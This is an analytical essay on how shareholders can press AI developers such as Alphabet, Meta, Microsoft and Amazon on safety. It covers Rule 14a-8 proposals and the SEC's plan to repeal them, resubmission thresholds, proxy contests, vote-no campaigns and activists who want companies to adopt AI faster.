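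The fund's votes at Alphabet in June 2026 were more cautious than its policy. Norges Bank Investment Management voted for a report on the risks of how customers' data is handled, which won 6.0% of the total vote, and for an outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation, which won 9.3%. It opposed writing AI oversight into the audit committee's charter because it saw no significant gap in how Alphabet managed or reported the risk. It also voted to re-elect all ten directors. The fund could not vote directly on whether Alphabet should follow its Frontier Safety Framework, because none of the ten shareholder proposals asked for that.

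At Meta a week earlier, Norges Bank Investment Management had supported an assessment of how AI chatbots handle personal data but opposed the proposal on child safety and executive pay. It also voted to re-elect Zuckerberg. An investor that accepts much of the case for safety may still reject a particular remedy or decline to vote against the directors.

Shareholder pressure on technology companies has nonetheless grown. *Technology governance shareholder activism*, a study of annual-meeting documents from the fifty largest technology firms, counted proposals meant to make technology less risky for society. These proposals increased rapidly from 2015 and made up a fifth of all shareholder proposals by 2024. The study finds that they influenced companies in some cases, and treats them as part of a wider social movement that turned to shareholder meetings because it could not get laws passed.

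That explanation fits the third argument better than the other two, since people in a social movement usually want more than a higher return. They also tend to own very little of the company. More than 40 investors backed the Alphabet proposal on customer data, and their combined holding was about $2.2 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*. Alphabet was then worth about $4.4 trillion, so they owned roughly 0.05% of it.

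## What can shareholder proposals achieve, and will they survive?

A shareholder with a few thousand dollars of a company's stock can put a proposal to a vote of all its shareholders at almost no cost. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires the company to print the proposal in its proxy statement and list it on the proxy card, the form most shareholders use to vote before the meeting. AI proposals at the largest developers have all lost, and in September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule.

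The rule dates from 1942. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, traces it to the spread of proxy voting. Once most shareholders had stopped attending meetings, a proposal raised at one had little chance unless the company had told absent shareholders about it. The SEC decided that a company misled its shareholders if it collected their proxies without mentioning a proposal it knew would be raised.

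### How a proposal reaches the ballot

The SEC's 2020 *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* lets shareholders file a proposal if they have held at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Each shareholder may file one proposal per meeting, of up to 500 words including the supporting argument. That leaves little room to explain how a company departed from a long technical document.

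The deadline for submitting a shareholder proposal is normally 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. Alphabet dated its latest statement 24 April 2026, so the deadline for its 2027 meeting falls in late December 2026. If Alphabet broke a safety commitment in January 2027, a shareholder would normally have to wait until the 2028 meeting for a vote on a proposal about it.

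A company that wants to exclude a proposal from its proxy statement must notify the SEC and the filer at least 80 days before it files the final version. Proxy Preview's *Contesting Proposals at the SEC* lists the permitted grounds, which include false statements, personal grievances and subjects beyond the company's power. The most important ground for AI proposals is "ordinary business", which covers proposals about everyday decisions that managers have to make and proposals that would direct managers in too much detail.

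The SEC has traditionally made an exception for significant questions of social policy, and guidance from February 2025 makes that exception depend on how much the question matters to the particular company. The safety of AI models ought to matter enough to a company that builds them. A proposal telling the company which tests to run could still be excluded as micromanagement.

Filing a proposal also opens a negotiation. A company may offer a report, a meeting or a change of policy if the filer withdraws it, and because so few proposals win, the offer can be worth more than the vote. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) counts 627 proposals submitted in the 2026 season, of which 398 went to a vote. A promise made to get a proposal withdrawn is usually no easier to enforce than any other voluntary commitment, which As You Sow learned from Facebook's child-safety reforms.

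If the proposal goes to a vote and loses, the result determines whether it can come back soon. The thresholds used to be 3%, 6% and 10%, and the SEC raised them in 2020 to 5%, 15% and 25%. They are much harder to meet at a company with dual-class shares. At Alphabet, outside shareholders can deliver at most about 32% of the vote, so a proposal needs the following shares of the outside vote to qualify again:

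| Times voted on in the past five years | Support needed last time | Share of Alphabet's outside vote |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 5% | about 15% |
| Twice | 15% | about 46% |
| Three times or more | 25% | about 77% |

The last column assumes that turnout is the same as in June 2026 and that every Class B share votes against. Even Meta's equal-voting proposal, which most outside shareholders support, is less than two percentage points above the 25% threshold.

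A company can use these thresholds to exclude any proposal on substantially the same subject as an earlier one that fell short of them, whoever files it, if the last vote was within the previous three calendar years. If a badly drafted first proposal about a frontier safety framework won only 4%, it could keep a better one from another shareholder off the ballot for three years.

### Why a majority does not bind the board

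Because state law leaves management to the directors, the SEC concluded long ago that a shareholder proposal ordering the company to act is generally improper. Filers therefore word almost all proposals as requests, which the board may decline. Lawyers call these "precatory" proposals.

Shareholders can bind the board to some extent by amending the bylaws, the company's internal rules. *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* (Ising, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses the leading Delaware case, *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), at length. In that case, a union pension fund proposed a bylaw that would have made a software company reimburse shareholders for the cost of running board candidates in certain contests. The Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders could vote on such a subject, but that this bylaw would be unlawful because it could force directors to pay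 even when they thought paying would harm the company.

By the same reasoning, a bylaw forbidding a company to release a model above some risk level would probably fail, because it would override the directors' judgement in advance. A bylaw requiring the board to report publicly each year on whether the company had followed its safety framework would leave release decisions to the directors and might survive. No Delaware court has ruled on either kind of bylaw, and at Alphabet or Meta the founders could vote both down.

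### What investors have asked AI companies for

In an early proposal, Arjuna Capital, a small investment firm, asked Microsoft for a report on the risk that generative AI would spread misinformation. It got 21% of the vote in December 2023. In February 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple supported a proposal from the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, for a report on how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it had adopted.

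AI proposals have since covered more subjects. According to Glass Lewis, the number of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time in 2026. It found that most of the other AI proposals in 2025 and 2026 also went to technology companies or companies in closely related industries, including IBM, Tesla and the online-shopping company Shopify.

| Request | Company and date | Support |
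|---|---|---|
| Report on AI use and ethics | Apple, 2024 | 37.5% |
| Report or assessment on AI misinformation | Microsoft, 2023 | 21% |
| | Alphabet, 2026 | 9.3% |
| Report on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Microsoft, 2025 | over 26% |
| Report on data centres and emissions targets | Amazon, 2025 and 2026 | 20.1%, then 18.4% |
| | Alphabet, 2026 | 7.4% |
| | Meta, 2026 | 6.9% |
| Report on improper use of outside data in AI | Alphabet, 2025 and 2026 | 12.4%, then 12.3% |
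| | Meta, 2025 and 2026 | 9.9%, then 10.2% |
| Formal AI oversight by the audit committee | Alphabet, 2026 | 3.7% |
| AI advisory council focused on workers | Amazon, 2026 | 0.001% |

Most of these proposals asked for a report, and those did far better than proposals to change how the board works. They also dealt mainly with harms that people can already see, such as data centre emissions or the use of someone's work as training data. None of the proposals in the table addresses the dangers that frontier safety frameworks cover, such as help with biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control.

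The most direct request a shareholder could make is for a company to report on whether it has followed its safety framework. Alphabet's 2026 ballot had no such proposal. In *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, a report by the proxy adviser ISS, Hong lists thirteen subjects that proposals touched on, including child safety, weapons development and board oversight. Compliance with a safety framework is not among them, partly because Microsoft and Amazon had no frameworks until February 2025.

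Such a proposal would resemble those that investors have tended to support. It would ask for information and measure the company against its own commitments, so the board could hardly call the standard unreasonable. A company can also leave out a proposal it has "substantially implemented", so it would probably reply that it already publishes test results with its models. However, those results usually describe the model and don't show whether the company kept each promise in its framework.

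Microsoft holds its next annual meeting on 8 December 2026. According to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), the ballot has four shareholder proposals, on climate disclosures, human rights checks, data operations in conflict zones, and splitting the jobs of chairman and chief executive. The board opposes all four.

The human rights proposal, which won more than 26% of the vote in 2025, concerns whether customers such as armed forces misuse Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), written to win votes for the proposal, reports that the proposal's 56 filers own more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million among last year's filers. It also quotes a co-filer who says a similar request at Palantir, a data-analysis company, received 56% of the votes not held by insiders.

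### Why support has fallen

At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, average support for AI proposals fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, by Glass Lewis's count. Most of the fall since 2025 must come from changes in which proposals were on the ballot, because the data proposal gained slightly at Meta and was flat at Alphabet, and the emissions proposal at Amazon slipped by less than two points. The fall in the last year is therefore weak evidence that investors have lost interest in the risks of AI.

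The 0.001% vote at Amazon is suspiciously low, since even very unpopular proposals normally get a percent or two. It suggests that the proposal was missing from most shareholders' proxy cards and that someone raised it at the meeting. If the 7.6% average covers ten proposals including this one, leaving it out would raise the average to 8.4%.

Average support also depends on which companies receive the proposals. By the higher estimate, outside support for the 2026 data proposal at Alphabet was as high as support for the 2024 proposal at Apple, which has no high-vote shares. An average across Amazon and two founder-controlled companies will fall when more of the proposals are at the founder-controlled companies.

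The larger drop, between 2024 and 2025, probably does reflect a change among investors. Support for environmental and social proposals of all kinds was already falling. Hong found that support for AI proposals also fell, but less steeply, except for the few environmental ones. Fund managers had complained that proposals were becoming too prescriptive, according to Proxy Preview's *2025 Update on SEC Rules for Shareholder Proposals* (2025), and in February 2025 the SEC made it riskier for large managers to press companies hard.

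Glass Lewis favours an explanation based on proposal quality, in which investors defer to the board unless the filer identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. The 3.7% support for the audit-committee proposal at Alphabet fits this explanation, as does Norges Bank Investment Management's reason for opposing the proposal. A filer with evidence of a broken safety commitment could identify a much clearer problem than any of these proposals did.

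Some of the remaining proposals are now subject to the resubmission thresholds. Shareholders have voted on the data proposal at least twice each at Alphabet and Meta, and it received less than 15% support every time, so under the current rule both companies could leave it off their next three ballots.

### Do proposals change what companies do?

The best evidence of what shareholder proposals can achieve concerns shareholders' own rights. Twenty years ago, directors at many US companies could win a seat without a majority of the votes cast. Ising and colleagues, company lawyers who criticise the current system, accept that proposals have been credited with spreading majority voting. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie 2026), a briefing for campaigners who want to keep Rule 14a-8, gives the example of proxy access, the right of large shareholders to list their own board candidates in the company's materials.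 Proxy access spread from 6 companies to about 800.

McRitchie also cites a study by the economists Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, who compared governance proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. Companies just either side of 50% should be much alike, so a later difference between them is likely to be an effect of the vote. The share price rose by 1.3% more when the proposal passed. The design is strong, but it can only measure the effect of passing for votes near 50%, and AI proposals at the big developers mostly get between 4% and 26%.

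Boards do not always carry out shareholder proposals that win a majority vote. Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben (2010) studied such proposals from 1997 to 2004 and found that the share boards carried out roughly doubled over the period, but only to about 40%.

The evidence on proposals that lose is about disclosure. Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021) found that large US companies that received environmental proposals later disclosed more about their exposure to climate change, especially when institutional investors filed the proposals. ICGN's *Letter in Response to SEC Changes*, from a network of large investors, argues that even modest support can start a useful conversation with the board. That seems right, but a company can disclose more and talk with its investors without changing how it behaves.

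It is hard to find a change at an AI developer that a proposal clearly caused. Microsoft published its first transparency report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after the misinformation vote, but it had already promised the report in its July 2023 commitments to the White House and would presumably have published it anyway. At Meta, state governments, not shareholders, won the time limits for teenagers.

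On this record, a successful proposal about a safety framework would most likely produce a document, which could still be valuable. A signed statement that the company had followed each of its commitments would make a breach easier to see, and would give investors and regulators evidence to use against the company if the statement was false.

### The SEC stops refereeing

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action letter", a statement that the staff would not recommend enforcement if it did so. The letters were not binding, but both sides generally treated them as final. On 17 November 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that its staff would stop judging almost all such requests, citing a backlog after a long government shutdown. If a company stated that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion, the staff would send a letter of no objection without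 checking the claim.

Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, said that this "hands companies a hall pass to do whatever they want" (Grogan-Fenn, 2025, *SEC Hands Companies Power to Exclude Shareholder Proposals, Sparking Investor Backlash*). But A&O Shearman found no evidence of unusually aggressive exclusions, and a slightly larger share of proposals went to a vote than in 2025. The number submitted, however, fell by 19%. Social proposals fell by a third, from 209 to 141, while governance proposals rose. Filers may have dropped the subjects that companies could most easily call ordinary business, such as product safety.

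Amazon, unlike the other big AI developers, has tried to exclude many shareholder proposals. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve. The SEC's staff agreed that it could exclude five, the filers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon gave notice that it intended to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. At the previous year's rate, two or three of them would have gone to a vote. Alphabet gave one such notice and Meta gave none.

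A filer who disagrees with an exclusion can now only go to court. Six did so in 2026, after half a century of few such suits. Three cases settled, including one that New York pension funds brought against AT&T, which agreed to print their proposal on workforce diversity. Of the other three, two went largely in the company's favor and one in the filer's. All three were about whether the proposal concerned ordinary business, according to Mondaq's *Recent Shareholder Proposal Litigation Underscores the Need for Shareholder Proposal Reform*, and the courts' answers are hard to reconcile. A small investor with $2,000 of shares can file a proposal but probably can't afford to sue a company like Amazon for excluding it.

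In August 2026 the SEC stopped reviewing whether a proposal is a proper subject for a vote under state law, the only kind of review it had kept. The same arrangements will apply to the 2027 season.

### The plan to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed to repeal Rule 14a-8 entirely. Under *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (Release 34-106383, 2026), the role of shareholder proposals would depend on state law and each company's own documents.

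The SEC's main argument for rescinding Rule 14a-8 is that it lacks the legal authority for the rule. The rule rests on Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which forbids anyone to solicit proxies in breach of rules that the SEC finds "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026), the SEC now thinks Congress allowed it to ban misleading statements and to make companies disclose what shareholders will vote on, but left the states to decide what shareholders have a right to propose. The SEC answers the objection that the rule has stood for 84 years by saying that "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority", as quoted in National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8*.

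There are good answers to this objection. In 1947, a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's authority to issue the rule in *SEC v. Transamerica*. The rule also began as a disclosure requirement. The SEC's original complaint was that companies were hiding proposals from the shareholders whose proxies they wanted, and it has the power to prevent that even on the narrow reading. The argument is weaker for the later additions. Ownership thresholds and a ban on proposals about ordinary business have little to do with disclosure, and it is fair to ask where the SEC got the power to impose them. But that would be a reason to cut the rule back, which the SEC declined to do.

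If the SEC repeals the rule, someone will probably sue, and a court will decide what Section 14(a) means without having to defer to the agency. A later commission could reverse a repeal made on policy grounds, but if a court agreed that the SEC never had the power to adopt the rule, only Congress could bring it back.

The SEC also argues that the rule costs too much. It estimates that rescinding the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*. McRitchie calculates that this is roughly $49,000 per proposal. At that rate, the four proposals on Microsoft's ballot cost it $196,000, which it earns in less than a minute. The expense would be a greater burden for a small company.

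The SEC acknowledged drawbacks, such as lower shareholder participation and legal uncertainty, but did not put a figure on them. McRitchie objects that the SEC gave the rule's benefits no value. If the 1.3% effect is right, one passed governance proposal at a $10 billion company is worth $130 million, over three times the annual saving. That is a strong argument for governance proposals, but it does little to support AI proposals, which haven't passed.

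Another complaint is that filers use the rule to bargain rather than to learn what shareholders think. The SEC infers this from how often they withdraw proposals in return for concessions. Ising and colleagues add that ten filers accounted for a substantial majority of the proposals in 2025. A few people do set much of the agenda, but they still have to persuade other shareholders, and a company that expects to win the vote easily has little reason to concede anything.

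Some critics of the rule object that it restricts shareholders. *Time to Rethink and Revitalize Shareholder Proposals* (2026) calls it a "method of federal censorship" because it put SEC officials in charge of which questions shareholders could ask. The Congressional Research Service gives an example from the early 1950s, when a shareholder asked Greyhound, the bus company, to consider ending racially segregated seating in the South, and the SEC's staff held that this was not a proper subject. State courts might have allowed the proposal, but they might equally have taken decades to decide, and the case law that would replace the rule today barely exists.

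### What shareholders could still do

Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting if state law allows it, but would generally have to prepare and distribute separate voting materials to win support from shareholders who don't attend. Another part of the same release would make this route less effective.

At present, if a shareholder sends materials to holders of enough shares to carry a proposal, the company cannot use the proxies it has collected to vote against that proposal unless it puts the proposal on its own card. Shareholders can then decide for themselves how to vote on it. Unions used this restriction at Warrior Met Coal in 2024 to get five proposals onto the company's card without relying on Rule 14a-8.

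Under the SEC's amendment to a neighbouring rule, 14a-4(c), the company could leave the item off and vote those proxies as it liked. It would have to describe the proposal briefly in its proxy statement, disclose how it planned to vote, and provide a box that shareholders could tick to withhold their shares. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, presents the box as a gain for shareholders, who cannot currently opt out (Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*). But shareholders who didn't tick it would be treated as having consented.

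Suppose shareholders vote 1,000 million shares, 850 million on the company's card and 150 million on the filer's. On the filer's card, 130 million are for the proposal and 20 million against. If the holders of a tenth of the shares on the company's card tick the box, the company votes the other 765 million against, and the proposal gets 130 million of 915 million votes, or 14%. If the proposal had been on both cards, and 30% of the shares on the company's card had been voted for it, it would have got 38.5%. Large institutions would probably notice the box, but many individuals would not, so the published result would become a poorer guide to what investors think.

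If Rule 14a-8 were rescinded, filers would still have one useful tactic, the "zero slate" campaign. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026) describes how a shareholder who opposes none of the directors prints a proxy card listing all the company's candidates and the extra proposal. Investors may prefer this card because it is more complete, so a company facing a popular proposal might still choose to include the proposal on its own card. A religious order is less likely to run such a campaign than a union or a hedge fund.

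In a separate release, the SEC (2026) proposed to end notices of exempt solicitation, the public filings in which investors argue for a proposal in more than 500 words. Investor Advocates for Social Justice used one to make its case against Microsoft. Campaigners could still publish the same text on a website, but it would no longer appear alongside the company's filings.

Everything else would depend on where a company is incorporated. Delaware law, which governs Alphabet, lets shareholders raise "proper business" at an annual meeting, but Delaware courts have never settled whether that includes advisory proposals. In October 2025, SEC Chairman Atkins invited companies to argue that it doesn't. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Chairman Atkins Comments on Rule 14a-8 Challenges to Non-Binding Shareholder Proposals* explains that if the Delaware Supreme Court agreed, other Delaware companies could easily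 obtain legal opinions for excluding such proposals. That could end advisory votes at most large US companies even if the SEC left Rule 14a-8 unchanged.

Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, already allows much stricter limits. A 2025 law lets eligible companies require a filer to have owned voting shares worth $1 million, or 3% of the total, for six months, and to solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes. No one could reach 67% at SpaceX without Musk's votes, so if the company adopted those limits, anyone filing a proposal about xAI's safety framework would have to solicit him.

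A company can also choose to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals. In September 2026 Microsoft agreed to apply the existing ownership thresholds for another year whatever the SEC does, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). It made the agreement with Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group behind the AI data proposals at Alphabet and Meta. Because of this agreement, and because it has no controlling founder, Microsoft is a sensible place to try a proposal on framework compliance.

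The public comment period closed on 20 November 2026, and as of early December Rule 14a-8 remains in force. A&O Shearman thinks a final decision is unlikely to affect the 2027 proxy season. McRitchie warns that the SEC could vote before then, and wants Congress to insist that the current rule cover proposals already filed.

### Pressure on proxy advisers

Proxy advisers matter most to investors who hold shares in hundreds of companies and cannot study every ballot. A favourable recommendation from ISS or Glass Lewis can sway many of these investors at once, so it would greatly help a campaign for an unfamiliar kind of proposal, such as one on AI safety tests.

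The federal government wants to reduce proxy advisers' influence. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what its title calls "Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors". The order told the SEC to review its rules on proxy advice and shareholder proposals, and to consider revising or repealing those that conflicted with the order's aims. The SEC has limited power over proxy advisers under the proxy rules, because a federal appeals court held in July 2025 that giving voting advice is not soliciting a proxy. The SEC now makes a similar argument about its own lack of authority under the same section of the law.

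Texas instead passed a law requiring proxy advisers to warn clients when a recommendation rests on anything besides shareholders' financial interests. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it against ISS and Glass Lewis. A recommendation to support a safety proposal could well have needed such a warning if the adviser based it on the danger to the public rather than the company's liability.

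Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations in 2027 and would instead help each client apply its own views. Campaigners would then have no single house policy to influence, and would have to persuade the firm's clients to write AI safety into their own instructions.

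## Can investors replace directors over AI safety?

Electing a new director changes who runs the company, and the result binds the board. Investors could try to replace directors over AI safety at Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder controls the vote, but no one appears to have run such a campaign at any company. Activist investors, who buy shares to press for changes, mostly want companies to adopt AI faster.

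### How a proxy contest works

In most years, a company nominates one candidate for each board seat, and all of them win. In a proxy contest, a shareholder nominates rival candidates and asks the other shareholders to elect them.

A dissident shareholder must first give the company the names of its candidates. Federal rules require this at least 60 days before the anniversary of the previous annual meeting, according to the law firm Stradley Ronon, and company bylaws often set a deadline a month or two earlier. Microsoft meets on 8 December 2026, so the latest possible deadline for nominating candidates for its 2027 meeting is 9 October 2027. An investor who learned of a broken safety commitment in November 2027 would have to wait until the 2028 meeting to run candidates.

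Each side then sends shareholders its own proxy statement and card. The dissident needs no minimum stake, according to Davis Polk's *SEC mandates universal proxy cards for contested board elections*, but it must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Both sides spend the following weeks trying to win over the large fund managers and the proxy advisers.

Since September 2022, the company's and the dissident's proxy cards in a contested board election have both had to list every candidate from both sides. Before this "universal proxy card", shareholders who voted by post or online generally had to choose one side's card and could vote only for that side's candidates. They can now vote to replace one director and keep the rest. Davis Polk expected the change to help dissidents who want only a few seats in order to "send a message". An investor worried about AI safety could nominate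 a single candidate and urge other shareholders to replace the director it held most responsible.

A contest at a very large company costs tens of millions of dollars, mainly for lawyers, advertising and firms that solicit votes. Disney expected to spend about $40 million on its 2024 contest, which it won, and Trian Fund Management, the larger of its two opponents, expected to spend about $25 million. A dissident must pay its own costs unless it persuades the board to reimburse it, while the company uses its shareholders' money.

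Most campaigns therefore end in a settlement. In the 2026 season, activists won 84 of their 85 new US board seats this way, according to a count cited in The Legal 500's *Shareholder Activism In The Energy Sector* (2026). The company avoids months of public attacks on its directors, and the activist gets a seat without the risk of losing a vote. The Conference Board's *The Recent Evolution of Shareholder Activism in the United States* found that activists who do go to a vote have had limited success under the universal card.

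In return for the seat, the activist usually promises not to criticise the company or seek more seats for a year or so. That would be a serious drawback for a safety campaigner, who might learn of a broken commitment and have to keep quiet. The settlement may also not last. The hedge fund Elliott settled with the oil refiner Phillips 66 in February 2024, then fought it for board seats in 2025 and won two of the four it wanted.

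If a company allows proxy access, large shareholders can put candidates on the company's proxy card and avoid the cost of a separate campaign. Reuters' *Former Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang can nominate two directors to company board* describes the usual threshold, which is holding 3% of the votes for three years. At a company worth $4 trillion, 3% is $120 billion, far more than the shareholders who file AI proposals own.

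### When a director loses

Under plurality voting, the candidates with the most votes win, even if most shareholders oppose them. If there is only one candidate per seat, a single vote in favour is enough to elect each candidate, so shareholders can "withhold" votes in protest but cannot defeat anyone.

Most large US companies have moved to majority voting, under which a director needs more votes for than against. They normally still use plurality voting when there are more candidates than seats, because a majority rule could leave seats empty.

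Even under majority voting, a director who loses an election may stay in office. State law generally keeps sitting directors in place until someone replaces them, so companies require the loser to offer to resign, and the board can refuse. At Alphabet, the board's governance committee reviews the offer. At Microsoft, a defeated director's term ends within 90 days, so a majority vote against a director would remove that person without a rival candidate or a proxy contest.

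### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

The best-known board contest over a social issue took place at ExxonMobil in 2021. Engine No. 1, a hedge fund launched in December 2020, won three of the twelve board seats while owning 0.02% of the company.

Engine No. 1 made a financial argument. Its letter to the board said that Exxon had underperformed, had failed to adapt as the industry changed, and had no credible plan to create value as the world cut its emissions, according to CHEManager's *Activist Investor Wins Seats on ExxonMobil Board*. Exxon was vulnerable to this criticism because it had just lost a record $22 billion after years of poor results and rising debt, as Hart Energy reported. MSCI's *Exxon Mobil* (2021) adds that the existing directors had little executive experience in oil and gas. In January 2021 Engine No. 1 nominated four candidates, including Gregory Goff, who had run an oil refiner,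 and Kaisa Hietala, a former executive at the Finnish refiner Neste. Investors could vote for them on financial grounds even if they did not care about the climate.

The fund also had powerful allies. CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, supported it from early on. *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (Stronski and Grossman, 2021) reports that large fund managers, other public pension funds and proxy advisers backed its candidates. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street alone held about a fifth of Exxon's shares.

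Other investors did some of the groundwork before Engine No. 1 existed. In October 2026 the SEC published a report on Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that presses companies to cut emissions. The Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions* (2026) summarises the SEC's account. After Exxon got permission to exclude an emissions proposal in 2019, the coalition's lead investors campaigned against the whole board. The coalition and several members then drew up an 18-month plan to file proposals in 2020 and recruit an outside activist for a contest for board seats in 2021. One of those members introduced the coalition's North American organiser to a fund manager who later joined Engine No. 1.

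Exxon made concessions during the contest. It set modest emissions targets, added directors of its own choosing and announced plans to sell carbon capture, according to Morningstar's *Exxon Battle Was About More Than Board Seats*. On 26 May shareholders elected Goff and Hietala. A week later Exxon confirmed that Alexander Karsner, a strategist at Alphabet's research lab X, had won a third seat.

Exxon later disappointed many of the campaign's supporters by buying Pioneer Natural Resources for $60 billion. The purchase, completed in May 2024, more than doubled Exxon's output in the Permian Basin, the largest US oil field. Exxon's board, including the three new directors, had approved it unanimously. *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treats the purchase as evidence that the contest failed to change Exxon's direction.

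The published assessments are mostly case studies and essays, which cannot show what Exxon would have done with its old board. Exxon did adopt a target of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, though this excludes emissions from the fuel it sells. But oil prices rose sharply in 2022, which made pumping more oil very profitable. The new directors had won on a promise of better returns, and they unsurprisingly supported a purchase that offered them. A director elected on the argument that AI safety is profitable could likewise support a risky release if it began to look profitable.

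### Would it work at an AI developer?

Engine No. 1 could win only because outside shareholders had enough votes to replace directors and the company's financial results were bad enough to make them want to. No large listed AI developer currently meets both conditions.

| Company | Can outsiders win a seat without the founders? | Recent results |
|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil, 2021 | Yes | $22 billion loss in 2020 |
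| Microsoft | Yes | Profit up 31% to $133.7 billion |
| Amazon | Yes | Profit rose in 2025 |
| Alphabet | No | Profit up 32% to $132.2 billion |
| Meta | No | Profit of about $16 billion in one quarter |

At Alphabet, a dissident must solicit holders of at least 67% of the votes, which would mean sending its materials to insiders because everyone else holds only 41%. Microsoft is a more realistic target. Three directors are leaving its board this month, and the company has nominated John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, for a board of eleven, according to AktienCheck. Nobody has announced a rival candidate. An investor who wanted one of those seats for a safety expert would have to explain why such a profitable company needed outside help, and the expert, if elected, would have one of eleven votes.

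A costly accident could change that. In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The investment firm Ancora launched a contest for board seats the next year. By then the railway had recorded more than $1 billion in charges for its response, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Norfolk Southern nominates own board slate amid investor takeover proposal*. Ancora won three of the thirteen seats. It campaigned on the company's operating performance and profits as well as its safety record, and rail unions disagreed about whether its plans would make the trains safer. An AI accident that hurt a developer's share price could lead to a similar contest, with safety as one complaint among several.

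The index managers who helped Engine No. 1 win would also be harder to recruit now. They support far fewer social and environmental proposals than they did in 2021, and the SEC has since warned them about joining such campaigns.

Companies have meanwhile found a way to collect votes from small shareholders, who often don't vote. Jones Day's *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-its-Kind Retail Voting Program* (2025) explains that in September 2025 the SEC's staff cleared an Exxon programme that lets individuals give a standing instruction to vote with the board. These instructions could decide a close vote, because holders of more than 3% of Exxon's shares had signed up by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026).

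### Activists want more AI

In most of the 2026 campaigns about AI, investors complained that a company was using too little of it. *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy*, by Dixon, Ryan and colleagues, describes three. The hedge fund Starboard told the travel site TripAdvisor to deploy AI faster. Elliott urged the London Stock Exchange Group to explain its AI plans better. Irenic Capital told Snap, the owner of Snapchat, that AI "can and should replace many existing roles". A month later, Snap announced that it would lay off 16% of its staff and use more AI.

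Irenic could not threaten Snap with its votes, because the shares Snap sells to the public carry none. Snap may already have been planning the cuts. If the letter did make a difference, it was because Irenic asked for something managers could expect to raise profits. Managers would not have that reason to agree to delay a model for more testing.

Proxy contests had touched on AI before 2026. In 2024 Blackwells, the smaller of the two investors that lost proxy contests against Disney, argued that the company needed an AI strategy and that one could lift its share price, according to Zonebourse's *L'investisseur Blackwells déclare que les problèmes de stratégie et de transparence entravent*.

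Miles, Rosewater and Williams, investment bankers who advise companies on such campaigns, describe the same pattern in *Activist Investors Are Holding Boards Accountable for AI Strategy*. They write that activists usually want a company to use AI either to cut costs or to grow. Some activists have sought board changes so that the board would oversee a faster transformation. The bankers had seen few broad complaints about companies spending too much on AI.

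The Legal 500's *When AI Becomes The Activist's Thesis* (2026) compares the present with the dot-com boom, when activist investors targeted internet companies only after the crash. If spending on AI slows, activists may demand that developers stop building and return the cash to shareholders. That could delay dangerous models, as some safety advocates want. It could also lead a developer to cut its safety staff, since an investor trying to reduce costs has no particular reason to spare them.

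### Voting against directors without a rival

A vote-no campaign asks shareholders to oppose sitting directors but proposes no replacements. It needs little more than a good argument and a way to publish it. Sierra Club Foundation's *Proxy Memorandum* (2026), written for the oil company BP's annual meeting, asked investors to vote against the chair, Albert Manifold, and told them not to send the foundation their proxy cards.

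BP's board had refused to put a climate proposal on the ballot. It cited legal advice but did not publicly explain its basis, according to Taylor, Kehoe and Bolger (2026) in *Minerva Proxy Update*. The proposal asked how BP was planning for a possible fall in demand for oil and gas, and its 23 institutional backers managed about €1.5 trillion, according to PRI's *Vote on Board Chair*. ACCR, an Australian shareholder campaign group, reports that 18.23% of votes on 23 April 2026 went against Manifold, BP's chair. BP's directors, like most, usually get close to 100% support.

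Manifold remained chair until 26 May, when the board dismissed him over "governance standards, oversight and conduct". Bloomberg's *BP Fires Chair Over Conduct, Governance* (2026) reports complaints that he had behaved aggressively and tried to bypass the board. The article does not connect his dismissal to the vote.

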